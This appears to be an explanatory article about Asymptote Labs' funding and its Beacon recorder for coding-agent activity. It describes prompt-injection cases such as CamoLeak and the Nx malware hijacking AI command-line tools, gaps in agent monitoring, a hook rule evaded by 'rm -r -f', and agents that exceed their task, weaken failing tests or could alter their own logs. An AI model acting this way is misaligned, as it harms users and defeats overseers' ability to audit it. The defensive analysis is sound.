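# Asymptote Labs' $5.5 million seed round and its tools for recording and blocking what AI agents do

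## What Asymptote Labs does and the terms needed to follow it

Asymptote Labs is a New York startup that makes software for recording and controlling what AI agents do inside companies. On 20 October 2026 it announced a $5.5 million seed round led by Tower Research Ventures, the venture arm of the trading firm Tower Research Capital. A seed round is an early sale of a stake in a young company, usually to professional investors, to pay for building a product and finding the first customers. Asymptote Labs will spend the money on engineering, hiring and sales, according to *Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M to track and control what AI agents do* (Stanciuc, 2026).

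An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and takes actions through software tools to finish a task. A coding agent is an AI agent that reads and edits code and runs commands. Well-known examples are Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Asymptote's free, open-source program, Beacon, records what these three and more than 20 other agent tools do. The company also sells a platform built on Beacon that it says can block risky actions before they happen. The route a request takes through a coding agent determines what such software can record and where it could block an action.

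### One request through a coding agent

In *Introducing Beacon*, Asymptote's co-founder and chief executive, Justin D'Souza, imagines a developer telling an AI agent, "Update the unit test for the billing retry logic." A unit test is a small automatic check on one piece of code, here the code that retries a failed payment. The agent edits the test, but then reads a file of secrets, changes the settings of the live servers and runs a deployment command. D'Souza's developer uses Cursor, but Claude Code works as well for following the steps because its maker, Anthropic, documents them closely.

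The request goes first to the harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, permissions and instructions. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness adds the conversation so far, the project's standing instructions and other context to the request, then sends it all to the model.

A model on its own can only return text. To act, it returns a tool call, which is a request to do something such as run a command or edit a file. The first tool call in the billing example is a request to search for the word "retry" in two folders. It contains little more than the name of a tool (Bash, which runs commands) and the command itself, which has not yet run on the laptop.

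The harness then checks the tool call against a list of permission rules. It checks the rules that deny first, then those that require asking the developer, then those that allow, and applies the first match. A permission mode sets the general level of approval. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes four modes. In Manual mode, the harness asks before file edits and shell commands. Accept edits mode allows file changes and a few common commands without asking, and Plan mode allows research but no changes to source files. In Auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in Auto mode, so unless a developer or employer changes the setting, most tool calls run without a person approving each one.

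If the call passes, the harness carries it out on the laptop with the developer's permissions. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A developer who can deploy code to live servers has the necessary credentials on the machine, and the agent can use them. Claude Code has no service account (a separate login for software), according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, and its records attribute every command and file edit to the person who started the session.

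The harness then returns the result to the model, which uses it to pick the next tool call. This loop can run through dozens of actions before the agent reports back. Attackers can also use the returned results for prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. A comment in one of the files the search found could contain an order to deploy, and the harness would pass it to the model with the rest. D'Souza's example gives no reason for the agent's detour. Either an injected order or a mistake by the model could have led it to read the secrets, change the server settings and deploy.

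Some tools are not on the laptop. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common way for agents to connect to outside tools and data. The harness can use it to pass a tool call to an MCP server, a program that provides access to, for example, a company's Slack messages or one of its databases. The model still requests the action and the harness still checks it, but the action may take effect in a system that software on the laptop can't monitor.

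A harness can run outside code at fixed points along this route, called hooks. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 of them for Claude Code. One fires when the developer submits a prompt, before the model processes it. Another, PreToolUse, fires before a tool call runs, and PostToolUse fires after a call has succeeded. Each time, the harness sends the outside code a description of the event. The model does not control whether a hook runs, so hooks are a better place for a safety rule than a prompt.

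### What a gateway, EDR and a SIEM capture

Companies watched their software and staff computers long before coding agents existed, and most of the tools they used for it still apply.

A gateway is a control point on the network between users or agents and a model or tool. It can inspect prompts and answers, stop confidential data from leaving and log the exchange. D'Souza argues that gateways suited chatbots, which only produced text, but fall short for agents, which act on the laptop, beyond the gateway's reach. His argument overstates the gap, because the requests that Claude Code sends to the model include tool results and every earlier turn of the conversation, according to Anthropic's documentation. A gateway that reads those requests in full can therefore recover the tool calls and whatever the commands printed. It can't recover who approved a call or anything a command did without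 printing it. If an agent's traffic takes another route, the gateway can't inspect or block any of it.

Endpoint detection and response, or EDR, works from the other end. An endpoint is a computer at the edge of a company's network, here usually an employee's laptop, and EDR software watches the processes, files and connections on it. For the billing request, D'Souza imagines a conventional log with five entries in just under a minute:

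- a search for "retry"
- an edit to the test file
- a read of `.env`, a file in which developers often keep passwords and keys
- an edit to a Terraform file, which describes the company's live servers
- a `kubectl` command, which deploys a new configuration to them

Every entry is accurate, but a security analyst could not tell from them what the developer had asked for or whether anyone approved the last three steps. The same `kubectl` command would be unremarkable if the developer had asked the agent to repair a broken server. D'Souza's alternative record puts the developer's request at the top, names the agent, the laptop and the code repository, and shows that the deployment had no recorded approval. He wrote both versions to make the case for his product. They show why the missing context matters, but not how often agents stray like this.

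Elastic, which sells both EDR and a system for searching security logs, monitors its own engineers' use of Claude Code, and its security team treats the agent's records and EDR's as complements. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* explains that the agent's records show the request and the chosen command, while EDR shows the processes the command started, the files it wrote and the connections it opened. For example, a single tool call that runs a build script may start many other programs, which EDR logs but the harness does not. Elastic has a commercial reason to recommend collecting both, but the records do differ, because the harness and EDR run at different points in the system.

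Elastic's team joins the two by time and machine in its SIEM (security information and event management), the system where a security team collects and searches logs. A SIEM depends on what other programs send to it, so if the harness sends nothing, an analyst who searches it for the billing incident finds only the five bare entries.

### Telemetry and OpenTelemetry

Telemetry is the set of records that a program sends out about its own activity, and OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the format and transport of such records. Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot all produce it, as AWS's *Coding Agent Insights* notes. Claude Code can send running totals such as cost, timed traces of each interaction, and log events, which are separate records of individual prompts, requests and tool calls. Security teams mostly want the log events. Here is a shortened one for the deployment command, with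 invented values in fields that Anthropic documents:

```
event.name:       tool_decision
event.timestamp:  2026-10-20T10:43:08Z
user.email:       developer@example.com
prompt.id:        7c1e4b52-...
tool_name:        Bash
decision:         accept
source:           config
tool_parameters:  {"full_command": "kubectl apply -f deployment.yaml"}
```

Claude Code attaches the same `prompt.id` to the developer's prompt and to every event that follows from it, so an analyst can retrieve the whole chain by filtering for that identifier. The value `config` means that the harness resolved the permission check without prompting anyone. It does not show why, because a company policy, a rule the developer saved months ago and the permission mode all produce the same value.

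Claude Code sends none of this until someone turns the export on. Even then, the default settings leave out the most useful parts, which are the text of prompts (only the length is recorded) and the arguments of tool calls. With those settings, the sample would lose its last line and show only that the harness accepted some Bash command. Anthropic warns that the arguments may contain sensitive values, so a company that wants to know what its agents did has to collect the arguments and then protect them.

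Agents that share a standard can still produce different records. The export from Manus, whose agent also runs commands, records a successful command as a `TOOL_CALL` event with the tool `shell_exec` and the outcome `SUCCESS`. Claude Code reports it as a `tool_result` event with the tool `Bash` and a `success` field set to "true". An analyst's search written for one format finds nothing in the other. A large part of what Beacon does is normalization, which means converting records from different harnesses into one common format.

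### Recording, alerting and blocking

Recording an action does not change it. The deployment in the example goes ahead whether or not Claude Code reports it. The record is useful later, when someone needs to find out what happened.

An alert needs a detection rule, which describes the recorded activity that triggers it. A rule might flag any `kubectl apply` command that ran without a person's approval. Claude Code has no such rules for the events it exports; according to Anthropic's documentation, alerting is up to the SIEM or other system that receives them. The alert also tends to come too late to prevent anything. Claude Code sends its log events every five seconds by default, so a quick deployment can finish before the record leaves the laptop, and an analyst reads the alert later still. The analyst can still undo the deployment or cancel the exposed passwords.

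Prevention requires policy enforcement, which means checking an action against rules before it runs, then allowing it, blocking it or referring it to a person. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the model tries to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The PreToolUse hook fires. Claude Code checks that the tool is Bash and that the command begins with `rm`, then runs a short script that the user has written. The script finds `rm -rf` and returns the decision "deny" with a reason. Claude Code cancels the tool call and passes the reason to the model, which can try something else. If the script were attached to PostToolUse instead, it would run only after the command had deleted the folder.

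A rule this simple fails easily. The script looks for one exact string, so `rm -r -f`, which deletes just as much, gets past it and goes on to the ordinary permission check. A broader rule would catch more but would also block legitimate work, which is worse than a false alarm that takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time.

D'Souza argues that good rules first need good records. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* quotes him calling a visibility layer, built on one normalized format, the "precondition for governance". He has a point about rules that depend on the task. Whether to stop a `kubectl` command depends on what the developer asked for, so the blocking software needs access to that request, whereas it can enforce a flat ban on deleting certain folders by checking the command alone.

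Asymptote's pricing follows roughly the same division. Beacon records what agents do, and the paid platform adds real-time detection, blocking, and rules that apply to prompts and tool calls, according to AlleyWatch, which interviewed D'Souza for *Asymptote Labs Raises $5.5M to Show Security Teams What Their AI Agents* (2026). Alerting is possible with either product, because Beacon can forward its records to SIEMs such as Splunk and Datadog, according to D'Souza's *Agent Visibility Beyond the Endpoint*, and a security team can write its own detection rules there without paying Asymptote.

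Blocking doesn't require a paid product either. Claude Code's permission rules can already block commands, and a company's administrators can equip every developer's machine with hooks that the developer cannot switch off. A firm that uses only Claude Code could build a fair amount of this itself. The platform is more useful to a firm that uses several harnesses, which would otherwise have to write and maintain separate rules for each.

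## 2025 to spring 2026: from checking AI-written code to watching the agents

Before they founded Asymptote, Justin D'Souza and Shukan Shah were early engineers at Doppel, a company that combats social engineering (attacks that deceive people) by finding and taking down fake websites and accounts that impersonate its customers. D'Souza told AlleyWatch that he and Shah had spent more than seven years building together. Itzikowitz (2026), in *Why We Backed Asymptote Labs*, credits them with Doppel's core detection systems, which processed billions of data points. Itzikowitz writes for South Park Commons, an investor in both companies.

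Doppel takes in millions of web addresses and accounts a day, according to OpenAI's customer story *Doppel’s AI defense system stops attacks before they spread* (2025). Simple rules and a small model discard the noise. GPT-5 examines the rest for signs such as misuse of a brand, another model labels each case malicious, benign or ambiguous, and GPT-5 then checks the label. If the system is confident enough, it starts the takedown automatically. Analysts decide the unclear cases, and Doppel trains the labelling model on their decisions. The story describes the system in October 2025 and does not name its builders, so D'Souza and Shah may have worked on an earlier version. Asymptote does a similar job, collecting a large, messy stream of records and picking out the few that need action.

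From Doppel the two went into the South Park Commons Founder Fellowship, a programme for people who want to start a company but may not yet know what it will make. Doppel's founders had also gone through it, and *Rahul Madduluri*, Doppel's short biography of its technology chief, mentions his time as a fellow. *SPC Founder Fellowship Fall 2025* lists South Park Commons' terms as $400,000 for 7% of each company's shares, which implies a value of about $5.7 million for a company that may not yet have a product. South Park Commons also promises another $600,000 in the next round led by an outside investor. Itzikowitz does not say which intake D'Souza and Shah joined, so their terms may have differed. They arrived knowing they wanted to work in cybersecurity but not which problem they would work on.

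### The first product

They began with application security for AI-generated code. Application security means finding flaws in software that an attacker could use, ideally before release. Itzikowitz does not explain how Asymptote's version worked, but products of this type usually run at the same point in a programmer's routine.

A developer, or an agent working for one, changes a copy of the code and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the shared version. The security product scans the diff, a list of every changed line, often along with the surrounding code, and can block the merge until someone fixes the problems it finds. One common technique is static analysis, which examines code without running it. A static analyser might trace the text a visitor types into a web form and find that the program inserts it unchanged into a database command, which could let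 the visitor run commands of their own. Other scanners look for passwords left in the code, or check the outside packages it relies on against lists of known flaws.

Code from a language model needs a few extra checks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that models often recommend packages that do not exist, and that attackers publish malicious packages under the invented names. Models also suggest old package versions with known flaws, because those versions were current in their training data. Agents sometimes delete a failing test or weaken it until it passes, and they routinely change files outside the task. A scanner can look for all of these problems in the diff.

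But a diff contains only the result of the agent's work. In D'Souza's billing example, the diff lists two files, the test and the live servers' settings. A scanner would have a fair chance of flagging the settings, but it would miss the secrets file that the agent read, because reading a file doesn't change it. It would also miss the deployment and the credentials the agent used for it, and the deployment would be over by the time anyone opened a pull request. For actions like these, OWASP's guidance recommends running agents in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine, and giving them temporary credentials for the task instead of the developer's own.

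*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) distinguished insecure code written by models from attacks on the models themselves. Asymptote's first product dealt with the first of these risks, but an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions can do damage without writing insecure code.

### The change of direction

According to Itzikowitz, the founders piloted their product with customers and spent months working closely with security teams. They learned that companies were giving coding agents to their staff while "nobody had a complete picture of what those agents were doing". The agents' activity was scattered across harnesses and machines, which made failures hard to investigate. D'Souza and Shah changed course, and built and released Beacon within weeks.

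This is an investor's account, dated the same day as the funding announcement, and it leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the first product. Itzikowitz doesn't name any pilot customers, say how many pilots there were, or say whether any of the customers would have paid. The security teams may have pointed the founders to a more urgent problem, or may simply not have wanted another code scanner. The change also had a commercial motive, as Itzikowitz writes that the same records could help engineers make agents more reliable and help businesses understand their AI spending, which made the opportunity "considerably larger" than the original one.

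D'Souza gives a different account. When AlleyWatch asked what had inspired the company, he said that he had found agents powerful but hard to understand and control while at Doppel, and that infrastructure was needed to show what they do. He didn't mention a first product or explain why the company spent months on one. The two accounts could both be true, since the concern may have begun at Doppel and the evidence may have come from the pilots.

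Other companies had the problem Itzikowitz describes. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* recounts how the company gave hundreds of developers an agent that could run commands on their laptops, then realised it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic wrote a 280-line script that runs from the hooks in Cursor. After a rollout in May, the script logged more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. Elastic also has a commercial interest here, and its account is only partly good news for Asymptote, because one short script was enough to record the agent's actions in one harness.

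Legit Security, an application security company, has made a similar move. It now sells a control layer for coding agents and argues in *The Missing Security Layer in AI-First Development* that security teams have no visibility into what agents do. In its survey of 117 security professionals, *Securing AI-Generated Code*, the top concerns about AI-led development were vulnerabilities and a lack of visibility. The survey supports the case for the product Asymptote's founders dropped about as much as the case for the one they moved to.

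D'Souza was more specific in *Introducing Beacon*, published on 14 May 2026. He warned that security teams may learn what an agent has done only after the damage, and gave three examples: code execution through Claude Code's project configuration, exposure of private code through Copilot Chat, and theft of credentials by malicious npm packages. His descriptions fit three well-documented cases that began in 2025. The companies and maintainers responsible had fixed the original flaws before Beacon came out, so the question is whether a record of agent activity would have made a difference at the time.

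### Claude Code's project settings

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file inside the project so that everyone on a team has the same setup. Anyone who can change the project can therefore change the settings, including hooks that run external code on each developer's machine. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three flaws that followed from this design. They reported each flaw to Anthropic before publishing their findings on 25 February 2026.

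| What the project's settings could do | Reported | Fixed | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run hooks without a clear warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 1.0.87 |
| Approve the project's own MCP servers | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 1.0.111 |
| Redirect traffic that carried the user's API key | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2.0.65 |

When a developer starts Claude Code in a new folder, it prompts them to say whether they trust the files there. The hooks flaw was largely in the wording of this prompt, which did not warn that answering yes would let commands in the settings run without further confirmation. Anthropic rewrote the warning, according to GitLab's copy of its advisory, *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025).

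The MCP and API key flaws took effect before the developer could answer. The MCP flaw let a project start programs on the developer's laptop. The other flaw sent the developer's API key to a server the attacker chose. The key is a secret code that identifies which Anthropic account to bill, so a thief could use it to run up charges. The thief could also read or delete files that colleagues had stored in the same online workspace. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the developer's agreement before starting MCP servers or sending requests to the model.

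Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated the attacks themselves and reported no victims. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the official record of the MCP flaw, includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed exploitation as "none" on the day of publication. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852*, the US government's entry for the API key flaw, confirms that keys could leak before the trust question appeared but mentions no theft.

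Similar flaws kept appearing. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes another way a project's settings could bypass the trust question. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) describes one more, which became public on 24 April, three weeks before D'Souza's essay.

A record of agent activity would not have prevented any of these attacks, and a log of tool calls would not have included their first steps. Claude Code itself ran the hooks and started the MCP servers before the model had requested anything, and the key leaked without any command being run. EDR would have been more useful, because it could record the new processes and the connection to an unfamiliar server. D'Souza proposes to record more than tool calls, including which agents are on which machines. If that inventory included version numbers, a security team could have found laptops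 running an old version of Claude Code and updated them sooner. This would have helped only with developers who updated by hand, since Claude Code normally updates itself.

The type of product that Asymptote abandoned could have stopped one form of the attack. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that an attacker might slip the settings into a company's own code through a pull request. OWASP recommends flagging changes to agents' configuration files in every pull request, and a scanner can do that before the merge. The scanner would not have protected a developer who downloaded a malicious project from the internet.

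### Private code in Copilot Chat

Copilot Chat is an assistant built into GitHub, the site where many companies keep their code. It has the same permissions as the person using it, so it can read that person's private projects. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher found in June 2025 that an attacker could use this access to steal private code through prompt injection. Copilot Chat followed instructions that the researcher had hidden in a pull request, and a weakness in how GitHub displayed images let the private material out.

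The researcher used it to extract the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project, and to search a codebase for cloud access keys. GitHub had fixed the problem by 14 August 2025, when it had turned off all images in Copilot Chat. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists press coverage from 8 October and classes the case as an incident that led directly to harm. That classification seems too strong, because Legit Security describes a demonstration and reports no theft by a real attacker.

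Turning off images blocked this way of getting data out, but Copilot can still read hidden text. GitHub acknowledges in its bug bounty rules that invisible instructions may influence Copilot's output, but a report can earn a reward only if it shows a concrete consequence, such as exposing data from another repository.

This attack is an odd example to use for Beacon, which watches laptops and could hardly have helped here. The assistant was part of GitHub's website, so no agent on the laptop read a file or ran a command, and D'Souza's essay does not list Copilot among the agents that Beacon covers. GitHub could have kept its own log of what the assistant read for each answer. After a real attack, a victim could have used that log to see which private projects had leaked. The log could have helped stop an attack in progress only if someone had noticed the assistant reading private code to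 answer a question about an unrelated change.

### The malicious Nx packages

On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Nx had about six million installs a week at the time. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, Strumpflohner traces the attack to a flaw in the project's automated checks on GitHub. The attacker used the flaw to steal the team's npm publishing token, which works like a password.

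Installing a bad version set off a script that searched the computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then posted what it found to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. It also tried to use AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to list files. StepSecurity (2025) called this the first known case of malware that exploited developers' AI command-line tools. *s1ngularity* (2025), by the security company Wiz, reports that the AI step succeeded in hundreds of cases, though the AI providers' safeguards sometimes interfered. The script collected GitHub tokens without using AI, so a developer with no AI tools could lose them too.

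Wiz found more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens in the leaked data, along with dozens of working cloud and npm credentials and about 20,000 other files. Two days later, an attacker used the stolen tokens to make over 5,500 private repositories public in about ten hours. The repositories belonged to more than 400 users and organisations.

The npm registry removed the malicious versions of the main package after about four hours. Two related packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning, nearly twelve hours after the attacker published them, according to the timeline in *MAL-2025-41440*, CIRCL's copy of the Nx team's advisory. The team then stopped using tokens to publish and required a person to approve every release.

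A record of agent activity could not have prevented the theft and might not have shown it. The advisory lists AI agents among the less obvious ways that a bad version could have reached a machine. If an agent had installed one, the record would show the install command but not what the script did next. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in an open-source policy tool for coding agents. NVIDIA's security testers therefore recommend controls in the operating system, which cover every process. Often no agent was involved in the installation. An Nx extension for a popular code editor downloaded the newest version of the package by itself.

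The record would have been most useful when the script called the AI tools. A recording of those sessions would have shown a prompt no developer had typed, followed by a search through the computer's files with permission checks turned off. A detection rule could detect this fairly easily. The alert would have come too late to prevent the theft of the passwords, but the company could have cancelled them. The advisory went out at 1:53 a.m. on 27 August, New York time, and the attacker began exposing private repositories around noon the next day. Anyone who cancelled their stolen GitHub token in those 34 hours would have kept the attacker from using it.

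A record could have shortened the harm here, though perhaps not by much. The script already left victims a clear sign, a repository with a distinctive name in their GitHub account. GitHub hid these repositories within hours, but the advisory told people how to check their account's security log for them. More than 400 users and organisations still lost control of private code. An agent recorder might have alerted some of them sooner, on machines where the script started an AI tool that the recorder covered, but someone would still have had to act on the alert.

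A waiting period for new packages would have had a better chance of preventing the theft. OWASP recommends blocking installs of any package below a minimum age. If a company had also made new versions of existing packages wait a day, including those installed by editor extensions, none of the malicious Nx releases would have reached its machines, because npm removed them all within twelve hours.

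## May and June 2026: how Beacon records what agents do

Asymptote created Beacon's public code repository on 12 May 2026, two days before D'Souza's launch essay, according to Hyrax's *The audit trail agents don't leave by default* (2026). The first version did little recording of its own. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor could already report what they were doing, each in its own way, and Beacon switched those reports on, gathered them on the laptop and rewrote them in one format. That helps explain how the founders could build it within weeks. It also means Beacon usually has no record of an action that the harness doesn't report.

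### From the harness to the log file

A developer can install Beacon on a Mac with a few commands, and it then runs in the background. Daily Dose of DS's *Your Agent harness needs runtime security*, a promotional but hands-on walkthrough from September 2026, shows the process. A company would more likely install it on every laptop at once through a device-management system such as Jamf or Fleet, both of which Beacon supported by June.

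Beacon looks for the harnesses it knows, then changes their settings so that they send out records. Claude Code and Codex can both export OpenTelemetry, so Beacon only has to turn the export on and direct it to 127.0.0.1:4317. A computer uses 127.0.0.1 to reach itself, so the records stay on the laptop. Both exports already existed. Anthropic documented Claude Code's as a beta feature in July 2025. Codex's is off by default. According to OpenAI's *OpenTelemetry events*, it includes the user's input, decisions about whether a tool may run and the result of every tool call.

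For Cursor, Beacon installs hooks that fire when a session starts, a developer submits a prompt, or the agent runs a command or edits a file. The hooks also cover approvals and other tool use, but according to Help Net Security, Beacon gets these details only where Cursor makes them available.

For Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, an administrator has to switch on record export for the whole organisation and supply a receiving address that Anthropic's systems can reach over the public internet. A program that listens only on the laptop's own address can't receive those records, so the company has to run and secure a receiver elsewhere.

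On the laptop, the records go to a collector, a program that receives telemetry, processes it and passes it on. Beacon's collector converts each record into the common format, applies the company's retention and redaction settings, which determine what to keep and what to mask, and then adds the event to a file called `runtime.jsonl`. JSONL is a text format in which each line is a JSON object, a common way of writing data as named fields. With one event per line, Beacon can add new events without changing earlier ones, and other programs can read the file as it grows.

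A developer can view the events in a dashboard that opens only on the same machine, or run a scanner that checks them against detection rules. A company can also forward the events to a SIEM. In May, Beacon supported one SIEM, the open-source Wazuh. By early June, according to D'Souza, it supported at least eight. Beacon works without an Asymptote account, and it sends nothing off the laptop until someone sets a destination.

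Beacon keeps its log in the developer's home folder, which is a weakness because a coding agent normally has the developer's permissions. Unless the company adds protection, an agent following an attacker's instructions could edit the log or remove the hooks. Agents already change their own configuration in ordinary work. *Gryph*, the security company SafeDep's introduction to a rival recorder, includes a search that found Claude Code editing its own agent instructions several times within 22 seconds.

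Agentmetry, an open-source recorder that came out later in the summer, makes such tampering easier to notice. It links the lines of its log with hashes, short fingerprints computed from the data. If someone changes one line, the hashes that follow no longer match. An attacker who can rewrite the whole file could still recompute every hash, so it is safer to forward each event promptly to a SIEM that the agent can't reach.

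### What an event contains

Daily Dose of DS published an event from a Claude Code session and two rules for searching such events. Together, they show most of the fields a security team would use.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | The time of the event |
| `event.action` | The type of action, in Beacon's common vocabulary |
| `event.fidelity` | Whether the harness reported the action directly (`observed`) or Beacon worked it out from weaker evidence (`inferred`) |
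| `harness.name` | The harness, such as `claude_code` |
| `harness.collection_method` | How Beacon received the record |
| `tool.name`, `tool.path` | The harness's own name for the tool, and the file involved |
| `command.command` | The text of a command |
| `session.id` | An identifier shared by all the events in a session |

Here is how the deployment command from the billing example might appear in the log if the developer had used Claude Code. The values are invented, and the whole object would be on one line in the actual log.

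```
{
  "timestamp": "2026-09-02T10:43:08Z",
  "event":   {"action": "command.executed", "fidelity": "observed"},
  "harness": {"name": "claude_code", "collection_method": "otlp"},
  "tool":    {"name": "Bash"},
  "command": {"command": "kubectl apply -f deployment.yaml"},
  "session": {"id": "3f0a92d7-..."}
}
```

The value `otlp` stands for the OpenTelemetry Protocol, which carries the records from Claude Code to the collector. The record keeps Claude Code's name for the tool, `Bash`, but an analyst doesn't need to know that name, because a search for `command.executed` finds commands from every harness that Beacon has normalized, whatever its tool is named. Other values of the same field include `tool.invoked`, `file.modified` and `approval.allowed`.

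The fidelity field is a sensible addition, because normalization can make weak evidence look as good as strong evidence. Suppose a company wants to find deployments that nobody approved. If Beacon inferred an approval from a pattern in a log file, a rule that ignored the fidelity field would not flag the deployment. The rule can instead require an `approval.allowed` event marked `observed`. Even then, "observed" means only that the harness reported the action. Beacon did not monitor the command directly, so its record would repeat any mistake in the harness's report.

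The printed event has a session identifier but lacks the `prompt.id` that Claude Code attaches to everything that follows from one request. A developer may make dozens of requests in a session, so an analyst with only the session identifier would have to match actions to requests by time. The `prompt.id` may well be elsewhere in the log, because by default Beacon also keeps the raw attributes it receives.

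Daily Dose of DS tried Beacon on one small job, in which Claude Code fixed a Python script that crashed on an empty list. Beacon recorded all three of the agent's actions under the same session. This shows that the route from harness to log works, but a three-step repair is too simple to show how much Beacon would miss in a long session with many tools.

### The billing request in two records

D'Souza's billing example is fictional, but he wrote out both versions of the record in enough detail to compare them. Both cover the same 57 seconds of work in Cursor.

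| An analyst's question | Ordinary endpoint log | Agent-aware record |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and where? | Not given | Cursor, on the laptop `justin-macbook-pro` |
| In which project? | Only file names | `github.com/acme/billing-service` |
| What did the developer ask for? | Not given | An update to the unit test for the billing retry logic |
| What happened? | A search, a test edit, a read of `.env`, a Terraform edit and a `kubectl` deployment | The same sequence, with the tool and command for a step |
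| Did anyone approve the deployment? | Not given | No approval recorded |
| Which files had changed by the end? | Two edits among the five entries | The test and `terraform/production.tf` |

The developer's request matters most, because it shows that a job confined to one test ended in a change to live servers. D'Souza gives two more examples of actions whose meaning depends on the task. Reading `.env` is normal when debugging on a laptop but odd when editing documentation. A Terraform change is routine in an infrastructure project but dangerous as a side effect of updating a software package.

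His ordinary log has less detail than most real ones. EDR products usually record which process started which, along with the user and the machine, so without Beacon an analyst could probably trace the `kubectl` command back to Cursor, but couldn't find out what the developer had typed. *AgentSight* (2025), a research paper published nine months before Beacon, describes the same divide between tools that watch the operating system, such as Falco and Tracee, and tools that trace the agent's own events, such as Langfuse and LangSmith. Beacon is mainly a tracing tool.

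"None recorded" could mean that the agent went ahead without permission, that the developer had allowed such commands in advance, or that Cursor didn't report the approval to the hook. Claude Cowork's export is clearer because, according to Anthropic, it records whether the user approved an action, the user rejected it, or it started automatically under existing permissions. A common format can preserve that information for Cowork, but it can't supply it for a harness that never reported it.

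The record also doesn't include the reason the agent strayed. If the agent was following an instruction hidden in one of the files it searched, that text would be in the search results. Beacon can keep command output, so the log might contain the text if the harness exported the output and the company hadn't chosen to exclude it.

In a real case at SafeDep, an employee noticed that Claude Code had read a `.env` file and then run a Python command while working on a public GitHub issue, where anyone could have planted instructions. The employee went through the session by hand and found a harmless explanation. The agent had been checking whether it needed certain settings before it fetched data from GitHub, and had used Python to process the reply. A rule that compared the request with the actions might well have flagged the session. Beacon's record would have saved the employee some time,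 but someone would still have had to read it.

### What the June version left out

The version Help Net Security described in June omitted kernel and process monitoring, shell history, broad browser and SaaS telemetry, and general attribution of credential use. These are deliberate limits on a young product, but they matter for some of the questions D'Souza set out to answer.

The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every program needs it to open a file, start another program or use the network. Because Beacon does not monitor at that level, it records a command but not what the command does. If the agent in the billing example had written the deployment into a script called `fix.sh` and run it, Beacon would have recorded the script's name. It might also have recorded the edit that created the script, from which an attentive analyst could work out what the script did. If the script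 had come from the internet, the record might contain nothing useful about its contents. Hyrax lists "process activity" among the things Beacon captures, but this is true only of commands that a harness reports.

AgentSight, the software that grew out of the 2025 paper, is built to cover this gap. It uses eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, to record both the agent's traffic with the model and the processes that follow. It works with Claude Code, Gemini CLI and any other command a user gives it, without relying on hooks. But it needs root access, or full control of the machine. Many companies would hesitate to grant that to a young open-source tool, and they can get process records from the EDR they already have. D'Souza told Help Net Security that early design partners were using Beacon alongside CrowdStrike's products.

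Beacon leaves out shell history, the list of commands a person has typed into a terminal. This spares developers some surveillance but leaves a gap in the evidence. If a developer had run `kubectl` by hand a minute after the agent finished, Beacon would have no record of it, and an analyst trying to explain a broken server might suspect the agent.

Beacon mostly can't record agents that run inside web products, such as Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. It can record that an agent on a laptop requested a customer's file from an MCP server, but only the service that holds the file can log what the server then did with it.

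The last omission is the biggest problem for the billing example. D'Souza's launch essay lists the credentials an agent used among the facts that give an action its meaning. The June version could show that the agent read `.env` and later deployed to the live servers, but not whether the deployment used a key from that file or a login the developer had saved months before. After an incident, a company needs to know this to decide which credentials to revoke.

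A reader of D'Souza's June essay argued that Gemma 4, an open model from Google, can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, with no outside service and no log, so Beacon would have nothing to collect. That is true if a developer writes a short program to connect Gemma to a terminal, because the program is a new harness that Beacon would not recognise. But Beacon takes its records from the harness, so it doesn't matter where the model runs as long as the harness reports what it does. D'Souza's launch diagram includes local models.

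### More harnesses, and machines that disappear

The launch diagram had six entries: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Claude Cowork, the open-source assistant OpenClaw, and local models as a group. About two and a half weeks later, D'Souza said more than 12 harnesses were supported. Daily Dose of DS reported at least 23 in September. In October, AlleyWatch and Stanciuc reported support for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and more than 20 others.

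Such totals show little about how much Beacon can record from each harness. Trove, a rival open-source project, gives more detail, with a table that sorts its 17 advertised harnesses by quality of support. Eight have what Trove calls native telemetry, one has partial coverage, three get a "best effort" reconstruction from files left on disk, and five have only a setup guide. Beacon's support may vary in the same way. SourcePulse's *agent-beacon by Asymptote-Labs*, an automated summary of the project from July, notes that some integrations depend on what the harness exposes and that one of them, for a toolkit called the Vercel AI SDK, was experimental.

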